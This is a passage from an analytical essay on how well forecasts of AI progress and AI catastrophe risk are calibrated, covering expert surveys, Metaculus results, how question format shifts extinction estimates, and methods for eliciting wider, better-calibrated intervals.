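Milestones often arrive later than forecast, but these misses attract less attention because nobody announces that something still hasn't happened. AI fell behind the 2016 survey's forecasts in games and robotics, but ran ahead of them in writing text and code. Levermore judged that laundry folding had just reached its 50% date without success. He also judged that winning at StarCraft was past its 50% date, though readers' comments led him to reconsider this.

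Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions on whether some development would occur by a given date. The forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would resolve yes, but 11 did. Calibrated forecasts would produce 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time if the questions were unrelated, and more often if they were related. Half of the questions ran for less than 77 days, so they are weak evidence about long-range forecasts. Some may have resolved no even though the technology was ready, because nobody tried to break the record or because a result's creators hadn't submitted it to a journal as the question required.

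Five of his date questions had passed their 75th-percentile dates. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about four of the five should have settled by then. Two had, or three counting a disputed case.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts for 2017. He had given 70% to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard video game, and 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved, and neither happened in time. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions that it made between 2018 and 2025, each for the following twelve months, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attached no probabilities to them, so the 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the predictions were overconfident, well calibrated or too cautious.

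A forecast also can't be scored if the measure it depends on is dropped. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people. OpenAI dropped that risk category that April, so the question was never resolved.

### How many tests does this amount to?

These exercises include well over a hundred questions but far fewer independent tests. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's project and the tournament, and a jump in what language models could do affected all the results at once. If the tournament's four AI outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.6 independent outcomes. Dillon's sixteen numerical questions were more varied, and with a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 they would be equivalent to three to six independent questions.

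The forecasts with known outcomes amount to roughly ten independent tests. Two come from the 2016 tasks (one covering language and code, the other games and robots), one or two from the language-model jump, three to six from Metaculus, and three from 2025 (benchmarks, revenue and public concern). This count relies on guesses about how correlated the forecasts are.

Ten tests show that forecasters often leave too little room for fast progress. Several groups gave a small chance to results that AI then achieved, though most of those cases come from the same few years and the same kind of model. But narrow intervals aren't inevitable, since most of the 2025 respondents who gave intervals did reasonably well over one year.

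There is much less evidence on whether forecasts allow enough for slow progress. Metaculus intervals seem to have been too short on that side as well, but a value that is lower than expected when a question closes is different from a milestone that arrives decades later than expected. Only a few date forecasts have reached even their 75th percentile. By late 2027, nine of the thirty-two 90% dates from 2016 will have passed, up from one when Levermore checked. The typical 90% date for HLMI in the 2023 survey is in the 2070s.

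## What happens to small probabilities of AI catastrophe?

A forecaster can place HLMI many years too early or too late, but can't give a probability below zero. Suppose a hundred people all believe that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction. If 95 of them write that down and five carelessly answer 50%, the average is 2.6%. Underestimates can't cancel this out, because no answer can be more than 0.1 percentage points too low.

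The five stray answers wouldn't affect the median, but using the median wouldn't help if everyone rounded up. To someone who thinks of percentages as whole numbers, 1% looks like the smallest answer that doesn't mean "impossible". If all hundred people wrote 1%, the median would be ten times too high.

An answer can also be far too low in relative terms. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but writes "1 in 30 million" understates it by a factor of 30,000.

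### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates, alongside its 2022 tournament and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the Institute showed the same sample ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in X in "1 in X".

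| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts | 6% | 3% |

The public's median probability of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to odds of 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths fall from 160 million to about 270. Which figure a government believed would determine whether it treated AI as an emergency or as a smaller concern than road safety.

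### Did the percentages inflate the risk, or did the examples shrink it?

Percentages may inflate estimates of small risks because very small percentages are awkward to write. One in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, whereas a forecaster using the "1 in X" format only has to make X bigger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for risks below 1%, since percentages would need decimals. It also reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20". Someone with a vague sense of danger might therefore give a higher probability when answering in percentages than in frequencies, but probably not one 600,000 times as high.

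Some people may feel that extinction is possible but unlikely, without having a number in mind, and write whatever seems small to them. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gives an example in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and suggested maybe 15%.

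The other explanation is that the examples acted as anchors. A respondent who has just read about newborn presidents has 1 in 10 million in mind, and she may take the list as a hint that her earlier 2% was much too high. Karger says that when the Institute removed the least likely examples in later surveys, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The list clearly influenced them, though he acknowledges that they may only have meant that the risk is very low.

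A supplied number can also improve an answer, as one anecdote from the interview suggests. Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000.

The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its test can't separate the two explanations. A survey could separate them by randomly assigning respondents to one of four versions, with each format shown both with and without the examples.

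| Version | If percentages inflate answers | If examples pull answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no examples | High | High |
| Percentages, with examples | High | Low |
| "1 in X", no examples | Low | High |
| "1 in X", with examples | Low | Low |

The Institute compared only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same thing. Each person should also see just one version, because someone who has already answered may take a repeated question as a correction.

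This design would show what changes the answers, but not which answers are accurate. To measure accuracy, the organisers would need questions about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning. Karger describes an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate small probabilities, though only a few hundred people had taken part so far. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, also describes a plan to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Because AI extinction has no known rate, a method that works for lightning deaths may still fail for AI extinction.

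It isn't clear how far any of this applies to experts. By September 2024 the Institute had not repeated the test on superforecasters or specialists. At least half the superforecasters put AI extinction below 1%, so they evidently don't treat 1% as a floor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce the effect. It also notes that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, and infers that examples are unlikely to lower their answers radically. That inference is weak, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to have spent time thinking about it.

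There is a separate reason to doubt answers as low as 1 in 30 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(extinction) = P(sound) × P(extinction if sound) + P(flawed) × P(extinction if flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that implies a risk of 1 in 30 million, and she is 99.9% sure the argument is sound. If the argument is flawed, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, 300 times what the argument implies. A considered answer of 1 in 30 million therefore requires near-total confidence in one's own reasoning, though this doesn't make 2% right.

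### Four questions about disaster in one survey

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI included four questions about disaster. In one, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Each respondent also received one of the other three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered the first question and 95% answered the randomly assigned one.

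| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers to the last question are too high to be consistent with the others. Human extinction from failing to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two, but its median estimate is twice as high.

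Much of that doubling comes from rounding. On the question about control, 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. If ten of the 661 had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. But the means also differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Naming a way for things to go wrong may make disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans *would* lose control and estimated what would happen next.

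The question about an extremely bad outcome should have drawn high answers, because it assumes that HLMI exists and doesn't require extinction. Its median is the same as for AI advances in general, but its mean is barely half as large, so the difference must come from the high answers. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among all the outcomes, so giving disaster a higher probability meant giving other outcomes a lower one. A question that mentions only extinction doesn't require this trade-off.

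Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference to these researchers' answers, but deadlines matter a great deal to some people. Karger describes a later project with 22 participants, in which the sceptics gave AI extinction a 0.1% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 25%. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 30% and 40%, so much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when the harm would happen.

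Forecasts also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The tournament's experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, and a 20% chance that by then some event would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters gave 1% and 9%. A newer survey of the Institute's LEAP panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, uses the one-tenth threshold for catastrophes directly caused by AI. Its probabilities are not comparable with those for extinction, even though people may call both "catastrophic risk".

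### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Rounding distorts small probabilities far more, in relative terms, than those near the middle of the scale. Rounding 48% to 50% multiplies the estimate by only about 1.04, but rounding 0.3% to 1% more than triples it, and rounding 0.3% to zero removes the risk entirely. When most people choose among 1%, 5% and 10%, the median can also stay the same while opinion shifts, then double from 5% to 10% because a few people changed their minds.

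An answer of 50% is harder to interpret, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea and don't mean that extinction is as likely as survival. *public opinion about existential risk*, a forum post, summarises several surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on extinction within 50 years. Between 11% and 18% of people gave a probability of at least 50%, and their answers alone would have added at least 5.5 to 9 percentage points to the mean.

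The median answers in Greenberg's surveys ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, while the means ranged only from 11% to 18%. The means depended heavily on how many people gave very high answers, and the medians on how everyone else expressed "very unlikely", so neither is a safe summary by itself. The numbers also don't show how many of the people who answered 50% meant even odds rather than "I don't know", though a survey could ask them.

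Survey organisers can also define the scale in advance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 50% for its respondents as equally likely to occur or not, and 0% as certain never to occur. That should discourage people from using 50% for "don't know". But if a form with the same definitions accepts only whole numbers, anyone who thinks extinction is almost impossible has to write 1%.

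Answers at the ends of the scale may also reflect confusion. When the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked how much less progress there would have been with half as much funding, computing or other input, more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. The survey team suspects some misunderstood the question.

### Ranges that multiply

Some researchers break a risk into steps and ask experts about each one, instead of asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concerns the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing and deploying malware with help from AI, compared with a baseline of 25% without AI. The researchers asked experts in cybersecurity and AI how the chance would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult security tasks. Eleven of the twenty experts they invited took part.

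*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to a whole model. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the model's inputs, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated the inputs again. These included probabilities, the number of attackers, how often each one attacks per year, and how much damage results. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts answered a four-step question for each input, a format meant to reduce overconfidence.

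The experts differed greatly in how confident they were in their own uncertainty estimates. Their estimates of how much AI would change an input varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. When the researchers had language models play the experts, the resulting probabilities were close to the human ones but less uncertain. If human ranges are already too narrow, replacing the experts with language models could narrow them further.

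The effect of narrow inputs is easiest to see in an invented model:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose the median estimates are 100 attackers, 10 attempts each per year, a 5% chance of success per attempt and $1 million of damage per success. Multiplying them gives $50 million of damage a year. Suppose also that the proper 80% interval for each input runs from a quarter of the median to four times the median, but the experts give intervals from half the median to double it.

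If the inputs are independent and roughly log-normal, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so with four equally uncertain inputs the result is √4 = 2 times as wide on that scale as a single input. The experts' factor of two therefore becomes a factor of four, and the proper factor of four becomes a factor of sixteen. The model's 80% interval runs from $12.5 million to $200 million, but it should run from about $3 million to $800 million.

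The next table keeps the experts' narrow ranges and shows the effect of treating related inputs as independent. The inputs could well be related, since a more capable AI might increase the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage all at once.

| Correlation between inputs | Interval reported | Proper interval | Chance that the reported interval holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.5 million to $200 million | $3 million to $800 million | 48% |
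| 0.5 | $12.5 million to $200 million | $0.6 million to $4 billion | 31% |
| 1 | $12.5 million to $200 million | $0.2 million to $13 billion | 25% |

When the inputs are independent, the range for their product contains the true value 48% of the time, the same as the range for each input. But the product's range is too narrow by a factor of four at each end, compared with a factor of two for each input. With independent inputs, the narrow ranges also imply mean damage of only about $90 million a year, while the proper ranges imply more than $500 million, although the median is $50 million in both cases. A planner who used the narrow ranges to budget for average losses would set aside less than a fifth of what she needs.

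Even honest input ranges omit the chance that the model lacks an important route to harm, which is the gap that Ord and his colleagues warn about. The companion paper notes that the ranges reflect each expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model.

### A single catastrophe has no hit rate

Nobody can check a one-off estimate of AI catastrophe by counting how often outcomes fall within forecast intervals, because there is only one event and the estimate has no interval. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and survival until 2100 would barely distinguish between them. Someone who gave extinction a 2% chance gave survival a 98% chance, and someone who gave extinction a 1 in 30 million chance gave survival almost 100%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 1.02 to 1.

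Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the problem as slow feedback and a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes. Such proxies were hard to find in Karger's later project with sceptics and concerned forecasters. The two groups disagreed by about 25 percentage points, and on average they expected the answer to the best question about events by 2030 to close the gap by only about one point.

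Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. Their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI did fall, from 6% to 3% among experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. This more than halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

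The inputs to a cyber risk model are easier to test. Attacks happen every year, so researchers can compare experts' ranges for the number of attempts or the cost of a breach with the actual figures. Good calibration on those inputs would make the model more credible, but it wouldn't show that the experts are right about an event that has never happened.

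## Which ways of asking one forecaster give better tails?

Changing how one asks a forecaster for a range can double how often the range contains the truth. Most of that gain comes from wider ranges, which improve the forecast only if the extra width goes to questions on which the forecaster knows less than she thinks. Researchers have usually measured how often the ranges contain the truth, but not whether the extra width goes to those questions.

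### Two dates instead of one range

To get an 80% interval for HLMI, one can ask the forecaster for a range of years that she is 80% sure contains the arrival date, or ask separately for the year by which she sees a 10% chance of arrival and the year by which she sees a 90% chance.

Soll and Klayman's first experiment, with 32 participants, compared asking for a single range with asking for each bound separately. Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and hit rate, was 41 percentage points for single ranges and 23 for separate bounds. For 80% intervals, that means hit rates of 39% and 57%. Assuming width was the only problem, the single ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and those built from separate bounds about 60%.

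Their explanation is that each question brings different evidence to mind. A forecaster asked for an early date might think of how fast coding tools have improved, while one asked for a late date might think of chip shortages or new laws.

The method takes almost no extra effort, but 32 people is a small sample. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, describe the improvement as slight. The fixed-probability questions in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI already ask for each date separately, so the answers should include any benefit.

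### Stating confidence afterwards

If people pay little attention to the probability in the question, the asker can leave it out. The forecaster gives a range that seems reasonable to her and then says how sure she is of it. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people were less overconfident when asked this way.

The anchored version of the invented forecaster gave 2030 to 2038 as her 80% interval, but her own smooth curve puts only about a 46% chance on those years. If she had chosen the same range freely and then estimated its probability, she might have said 46% rather than 80%.

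In an experiment in Welsh and Begg (2018), *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, students looked at displays of circles and gave a minimum and a maximum for the number of circles. Those limits should have meant they were certain of the range, but they said they were about 75% confident, and their ranges contained the true number only about a quarter of the time. Measuring overconfidence against their stated confidence instead of 100% reduced it from about 75 points to about 50, but did not make the ranges any wider.

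The four-step method combines this idea with separate bounds. An expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and then her confidence that the truth lies between the limits. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the method in three studies, with groups of 21, 24 and 34 experts who forecast rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, with a margin of error from about 60% to 76%. On a bell curve, such intervals are nearly four-fifths as wide as they should be.

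This is one of the better results for experts forecasting in their own fields. But the claim of a large improvement is based partly on a comparison with older studies, which used different people and questions. Two of the three studies also compared the four-step method with asking for a best guess and the two limits at a set confidence level. The four-step method did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range is 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be tiny.

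There is also a problem with turning the answers into percentiles. If the forecaster gives 2030, 2038, a best guess of 2032 and 46% confidence, somebody has to stretch her range to 80%. Stretching each side in proportion to the confidence puts the upper end at 2042. Assuming a log-normal curve puts it at about 2052. Her actual 90th percentile is 2045. The analyst's rule therefore decides much of the upper tail, and a proportional rule can even produce a lower end that has already passed. (A low date of 2027 with 60% confidence would become 2025.)

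### Judging a range and adjusting it

People seem to be better at judging ranges than at producing them, so Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) proposed having people judge an interval repeatedly as it changes. For example, a computer could show the forecaster 2030 to 2038 and ask how likely HLMI is to arrive in those years. If she says 50%, the computer widens the range and asks again, until she says 80%.

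If the small-sample explanation for narrow intervals is right, this should work, because people would be roughly calibrated when someone else supplies the range.

Welsh and Begg review the evidence and report that some overconfidence remains even when people only judge ranges. They also cite an experiment by Ferretti and colleagues (2016) in which people produced a range and then evaluated it themselves, with limited benefit. This tests the idea less stringently than using a range that keeps changing, but it's closer to what would be practical in most surveys.

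A rule that stops at the first answer of 80% can also introduce bias. If the forecaster's judgements vary by ten points from one moment to the next, she will sometimes give 80% to a range she would usually rate at 70%, and the computer will stop too early. Each extra round makes this more likely. Starting with a very wide range and shrinking it would push the error in the other direction, so researchers could try both and compare the results.

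A related method that takes less effort is to challenge the forecaster's range. Welsh and Begg showed some participants values outside their ranges and let them revise. They asked others to imagine that their range was wrong and say which side of it the truth was more likely to be on. Neither approach helped much. On general-knowledge questions, the second group's hit rate was 38.7%, against 37.3% for people who gave only a minimum, a maximum and a best guess.

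### A probability for every period

All the methods so far leave the forecaster free to ignore most of the possible answers. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) instead divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and had people spread 100% across them. A computer then calculated the 90% interval from those percentages. These intervals were wider than those that other people stated directly, and they contained the correct answer more often.

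Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the obvious explanation, that having to consider every bin makes people notice outcomes they would otherwise have missed. But they had also noticed that people may feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, including those they think impossible. Suppose a form has ten periods for HLMI, and a forecaster puts 2% in each of five late periods that she rules out. Those periods then hold 10% of her probability, so the upper end of her 90% interval falls in one of them.

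To get around this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some then filled in eight bins, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. Finally, everyone rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the result, and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it.

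Fans who filled in the bins put the chance about four percentage points higher than fans who did neither. If the bins had made them less sure, they should have given lower chances and bet less. Everyone was already too confident, since the predictions were within five points 38% of the time and the average estimate of that chance was 60%.

In a larger study, 1,816 people guessed what share of respondents preferred, say, Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in the bins again raised confidence by four to five points compared with not filling them in, whether people did so before or after making the prediction. The predictions were no more accurate. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in the bins usually increased confidence and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons suggest that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe.

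In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could check, the bins still gave wider 90% intervals. So a person can produce a wider distribution and yet feel surer of her prediction. Hu and Simmons trust the feeling more than the width of the intervals, because in the football study the feeling predicted who would bet, while the width barely did.

Unlike a psychologist, I would focus on the 90th percentile in a published AI forecast, because readers use that number and not the forecaster's feeling of confidence.

 

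If the form leads people to widen forecasts that were too narrow, the forecasts improve, even though people widened them for a poor reason. But the form may add the same width to forecasts that didn't need it, such as those of economists forecasting a few months ahead, who were already cautious enough.

### Two ways to divide the years to 2100

Whoever designs the form has to choose the bins, and that choice can shape the answers. Suppose the invented forecaster has to divide her probability for HLMI among five periods, and that she moves each answer a fifth of the way towards an equal split, because an empty-looking bin seems wrong to her. The table shows what happens with two sets of periods. (She gives almost no chance to a date after 2100.)

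| Periods on the form | Chance of arrival after 2040: her belief | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–40, 2041–55, 2056–70, 2071–85, 2086–2100 | 17% | 29% |
| 2026–28, 2029–30, 2031–33, 2034–40, 2041–2100 | 17% | 17% |

Forecasters put some probability in each bin after 2040. Four of the five bins come after 2040 when the periods are equal, but only one does when the early periods are short.

The two forms also leave different parts of her forecast unclear. On the first, 71% of her answer goes into the years up to 2040, so her 10th percentile and median could fall anywhere in those years. On the second, her 90th percentile could fall anywhere from 2041 to 2100. A form with short early periods, longer later ones and a separate box for "after 2100 or never" would reduce both problems, but its designer would still have to guess where the forecaster's curve lies.

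It is unclear how strongly people lean towards splitting probability equally. AI researchers asked about full automation of labour put most of their probability after the last year in the question, so they clearly didn't just split it equally.

The choice of bins did affect people's answers in an experiment in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020). Eyting and Schmidt showed 45 people 225 dots and asked for the probability that the number of dots fell in each of four bins. For some people, the boundaries were 150, 200 and 250. Others had boundaries 50 dots higher, or bins half as wide. Raising the boundaries by 50 dots raised the mean of people's distributions by about 40 dots, and halving the bin width cut the standard deviation by about 11 dots.

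Part of this comes from how Eyting and Schmidt did the calculations. They placed each bin's probability at its midpoint and treated the open-ended outer bins as no wider than their neighbours. Someone convinced that there were 130 dots would therefore get an average of 125 with the first boundaries and 175 with the higher ones, even if the bins didn't influence her. Narrow bins also limit how large the calculated spread can be. But the average with the original wide bins was about 205, well inside the middle of the form, so the calculations probably can't explain the whole 40-dot shift.

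### Comparing dates instead of producing them

In more-or-less elicitation, the forecaster compares pairs of values instead of estimating one herself. Someone first sets a very wide range. A computer then picks two values from it at random, and the forecaster chooses the one she thinks is closer to the truth and gives her confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. She does this ten times.

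Suppose the starting range for HLMI is 2026 to 2126 and the computer shows 2040 and 2090. If the forecaster is certain that 2040 is closer, the computer removes every year after 2065, the midpoint. If she is only 70% sure, it removes nothing. After ten rounds, her range is every year she hasn't ruled out.

Welsh and Begg designed the method partly around the anchoring account. Suppose a forecaster finds any year from 2038 to 2055 defensible as an upper limit. She may stop at 2038 if she starts from 2032 and moves outwards, but she should stop at 2055 if she starts far out and moves inwards. The random pairs are also meant to keep any one number from becoming an anchor, and ten judgements should average out some of the noise in a single one.

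They compared it with direct questions in several experiments. In one, 158 oil-industry staff forecast prices, share values and local weather 7 and 28 days ahead.

| Task | Hit rate, direct questions | Hit rate, more-or-less method |
|---|---|---|
| Counting circles | 22% to 27% | 85% |
| General knowledge | 37% to 39% | 72% |
| Forecasts by oil staff | about 75% | about 93% |

These ranges were supposed to be certain, so even 93% is too low. The oil staff's gain of about 18 points is no bigger than the gain from asking for two separate bounds, but the gains on the other two tasks are much larger.

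Much of the gain came from wider ranges. In the circles experiment, the direct ranges averaged about 80 circles wide and the more-or-less ranges 264. The true number was always between 100 and 300, so a person who answered "100 to 300" every time would have had a perfect hit rate with ranges only 200 wide, narrower than the more-or-less average. The participants didn't know those limits, but the comparison shows that a high hit rate can be weak evidence of skill.

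The starting range is the other weakness. For ten of the fifteen general-knowledge questions, the experimenters set it from zero to two or five times the true answer, which they could do only because they knew the answer. The other five questions asked for percentages, which have natural limits. On those, people using the more-or-less method were overconfident by about 20 points, compared with 18 and 25 for the direct methods. Their hit rates were higher, but so were the hit rates they expected. Yet the method's advantage was largest for the widest starting ranges, which is hard to explain if the ranges produced all of it. Each group contained different questions, so it remains unsettled how much of the advantage came from the ranges.

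Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question in advance, so a range set beforehand can exclude it. Welsh and Begg set the starting range for the price of silver too narrow for their American participants. The price moved so far that some of them couldn't have captured it whatever they chose, and the analysis left that question out. Tails are meant to cover such surprises, and a form for HLMI that stopped at 2100 could fail in the same way.

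It is also unclear which part of the method helps. In another experiment with circles, people gave a minimum and a maximum ten times for the same display, hidden among thirty others. The range from their lowest minimum to their highest maximum contained the truth 89% of the time, almost the same as the 91% for the more-or-less method. Asking repeatedly may therefore account for much of the benefit, though a range built this way gets wider with repetition and doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

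Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, tested whether the more-or-less method reduces the effect of anchors. They asked 62 people whether an Australian football team would score more or less than a given number, then had them predict the score. Direct predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with that number, compared with 0.02 for predictions from the more-or-less method. But the average error was higher with the more-or-less method (46 points, against 40 with direct questions), perhaps because comparing random values adds noise or draws estimates towards the middle of the starting range.

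Getting percentiles from the final range requires another assumption, about the shape of the distribution. Welsh and Begg suggest fitting a triangular distribution to the minimum, best guess and maximum. If those were 2027, 2032 and 2075 for HLMI, the 10th percentile would be 2032, the median 2043 and the 90th percentile 2061, so the forecaster's best guess would become her early tail. A log-normal curve would suit dates better, but the example shows that a wide enough range doesn't guarantee sensible tails.

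### Paying for honest percentiles

A forecaster may hold a wide distribution but report a narrow one because she wants to sound informative or doesn't take the question seriously. Payment can give her a reason to report what she believes. Like the pinball loss, the payment rule penalizes errors on one side more than errors on the other.

Eyting and Schmidt elicit percentiles without mentioning them to participants. They ask for three predictions of the same quantity: one for when underestimating costs a third as much as overestimating, one for when both cost the same, and one for when overestimating costs a third as much as underestimating. The best answers are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of what the participant believes. To get the 10th and 90th, one error would have to cost nine times as much as the other.

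Errors reduce the chance of winning a prize, not its size, which is fixed. If errors reduced the prize, people who dislike risk would protect themselves by spreading their predictions too widely. The starting balance also has to be large enough. Someone who loses everything once she is wrong by twenty years has no reason to care whether she is wrong by twenty or fifty, so she will neglect her tails.

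In the main experiment, 282 students made predictions about dice, dots, random numbers, numbered balls and past temperatures in Frankfurt. Half made the three predictions and half gave probabilities for four bins. Eyting and Schmidt scored the results with the pinball loss, so this is one of the few comparisons that account for both accuracy and width.

Neither method was better throughout. At first they did about equally well, except that the three predictions were worse for the dots. After a strong hint, such as the results of six of the ten dice, the students making predictions improved more than those using bins, and the difference was significant at the median and the 75th percentile. One reason may be that the bins stayed fixed after the students' beliefs had changed. The predictions were also quicker to make.

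Honest reporting didn't eliminate overconfidence, however. Both groups' distributions were too narrow for the numbered balls and too wide for the dice. We should expect this if people are sincerely wrong about how much they know, since a payoff can only get them to report what they believe. Both groups were paid, so the experiment can't show the effect of payment.

Payment is also hard to arrange for distant milestones, though it would be easy for next year's benchmark scores. A forecaster has little reason to think carefully about her 90th percentile for HLMI if the money arrives in 2045.

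### Warnings and feedback

The simplest method is to tell people that their ranges will be too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa asked people to spread out their outer percentiles, which raised the share of true values that fell inside their 50% intervals from 33% to 43%.

Block and Harper found in a preliminary experiment that just telling people about overconfidence made no difference. The printed warning in their Experiment 1 did raise the hit rate on unfamiliar quantities, from 29% to 38%. The ranges were somewhat wider, with the upper end going from 3.6 to 4.4 times the lower end, but this difference was not statistically significant with 25 people in each group.

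A warning about overconfidence doesn't show people *where* they are overconfident. On familiar quantities, where the unwarned students were already calibrated, the warned students had a hit rate of 54.3%. That isn't reliably above 50%, but a stronger warning could easily make good intervals too wide. A warning also doesn't show an AI forecaster whether to extend her early tail, her late tail or both.

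Feedback on a person's own forecasts could help if she saw many outcomes. The finance chiefs who made repeated forecasts widened their intervals after a miss, but not nearly enough. They saw one outcome at a time, months after the forecast, and stock returns have little pattern to learn. Welsh and Begg make a similar point about the oil industry, where experts don't get the regular decisions and feedback that reliable intuition requires.

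Practice with a better form might also help with later questions. Haran and colleagues found that people who had filled in bins later gave wider 90% intervals on some questions, but Hu and Simmons couldn't reproduce the effect in a cleaner version of the test.

An AI forecaster could practise on benchmark questions that resolve within months and find out whether she tends to be too sure about short-term progress. This practice is much less certain to improve her dates for HLMI, because forecasters who are calibrated a few months ahead can still be overconfident at longer range.

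### Wider intervals and better scores

The table separates three things a method might improve. A better score here means better accuracy after accounting for width, or at least a more accurate central estimate.

| Method | Wider intervals? | More hits or less overconfidence? | Better scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bounds | Probably | Overconfidence fell from 41 to 23 points | Not shown |
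| Confidence stated afterwards | No, the same range gets a lower probability | Less overconfidence | Not shown |
| Judging and adjusting a range | Depends on the judgements | Less overconfidence, but some remains | Not shown |
| Four-step method | After stretching to 80% | 68% hits for 80% intervals | Not shown |
| Probabilities for every bin | Yes | More hits, but no less confidence in the prediction | Not shown |
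| More-or-less method | Yes, much wider | Far more hits | Mixed results for best guesses |
| Payoffs for honest percentiles | Not consistently | Still too narrow on some tasks | About equal to bins, better after a strong hint |
| Warnings | Slightly, if at all | About ten points more hits | Not shown |
| Feedback | Yes, after a miss | Intervals still far too narrow | Not shown |

None of these experiments asked about AI. The nearest case is the four-step question that cybersecurity experts answered for a model of AI-assisted attacks, but that study had no comparison group, and nobody has checked the experts' ranges against outcomes. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI randomly assigned people to different question types and found that the wording affected their answers, but it didn't show which wording gives better tails. In the AI Digest survey, 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome,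 but everyone answered in the same format.

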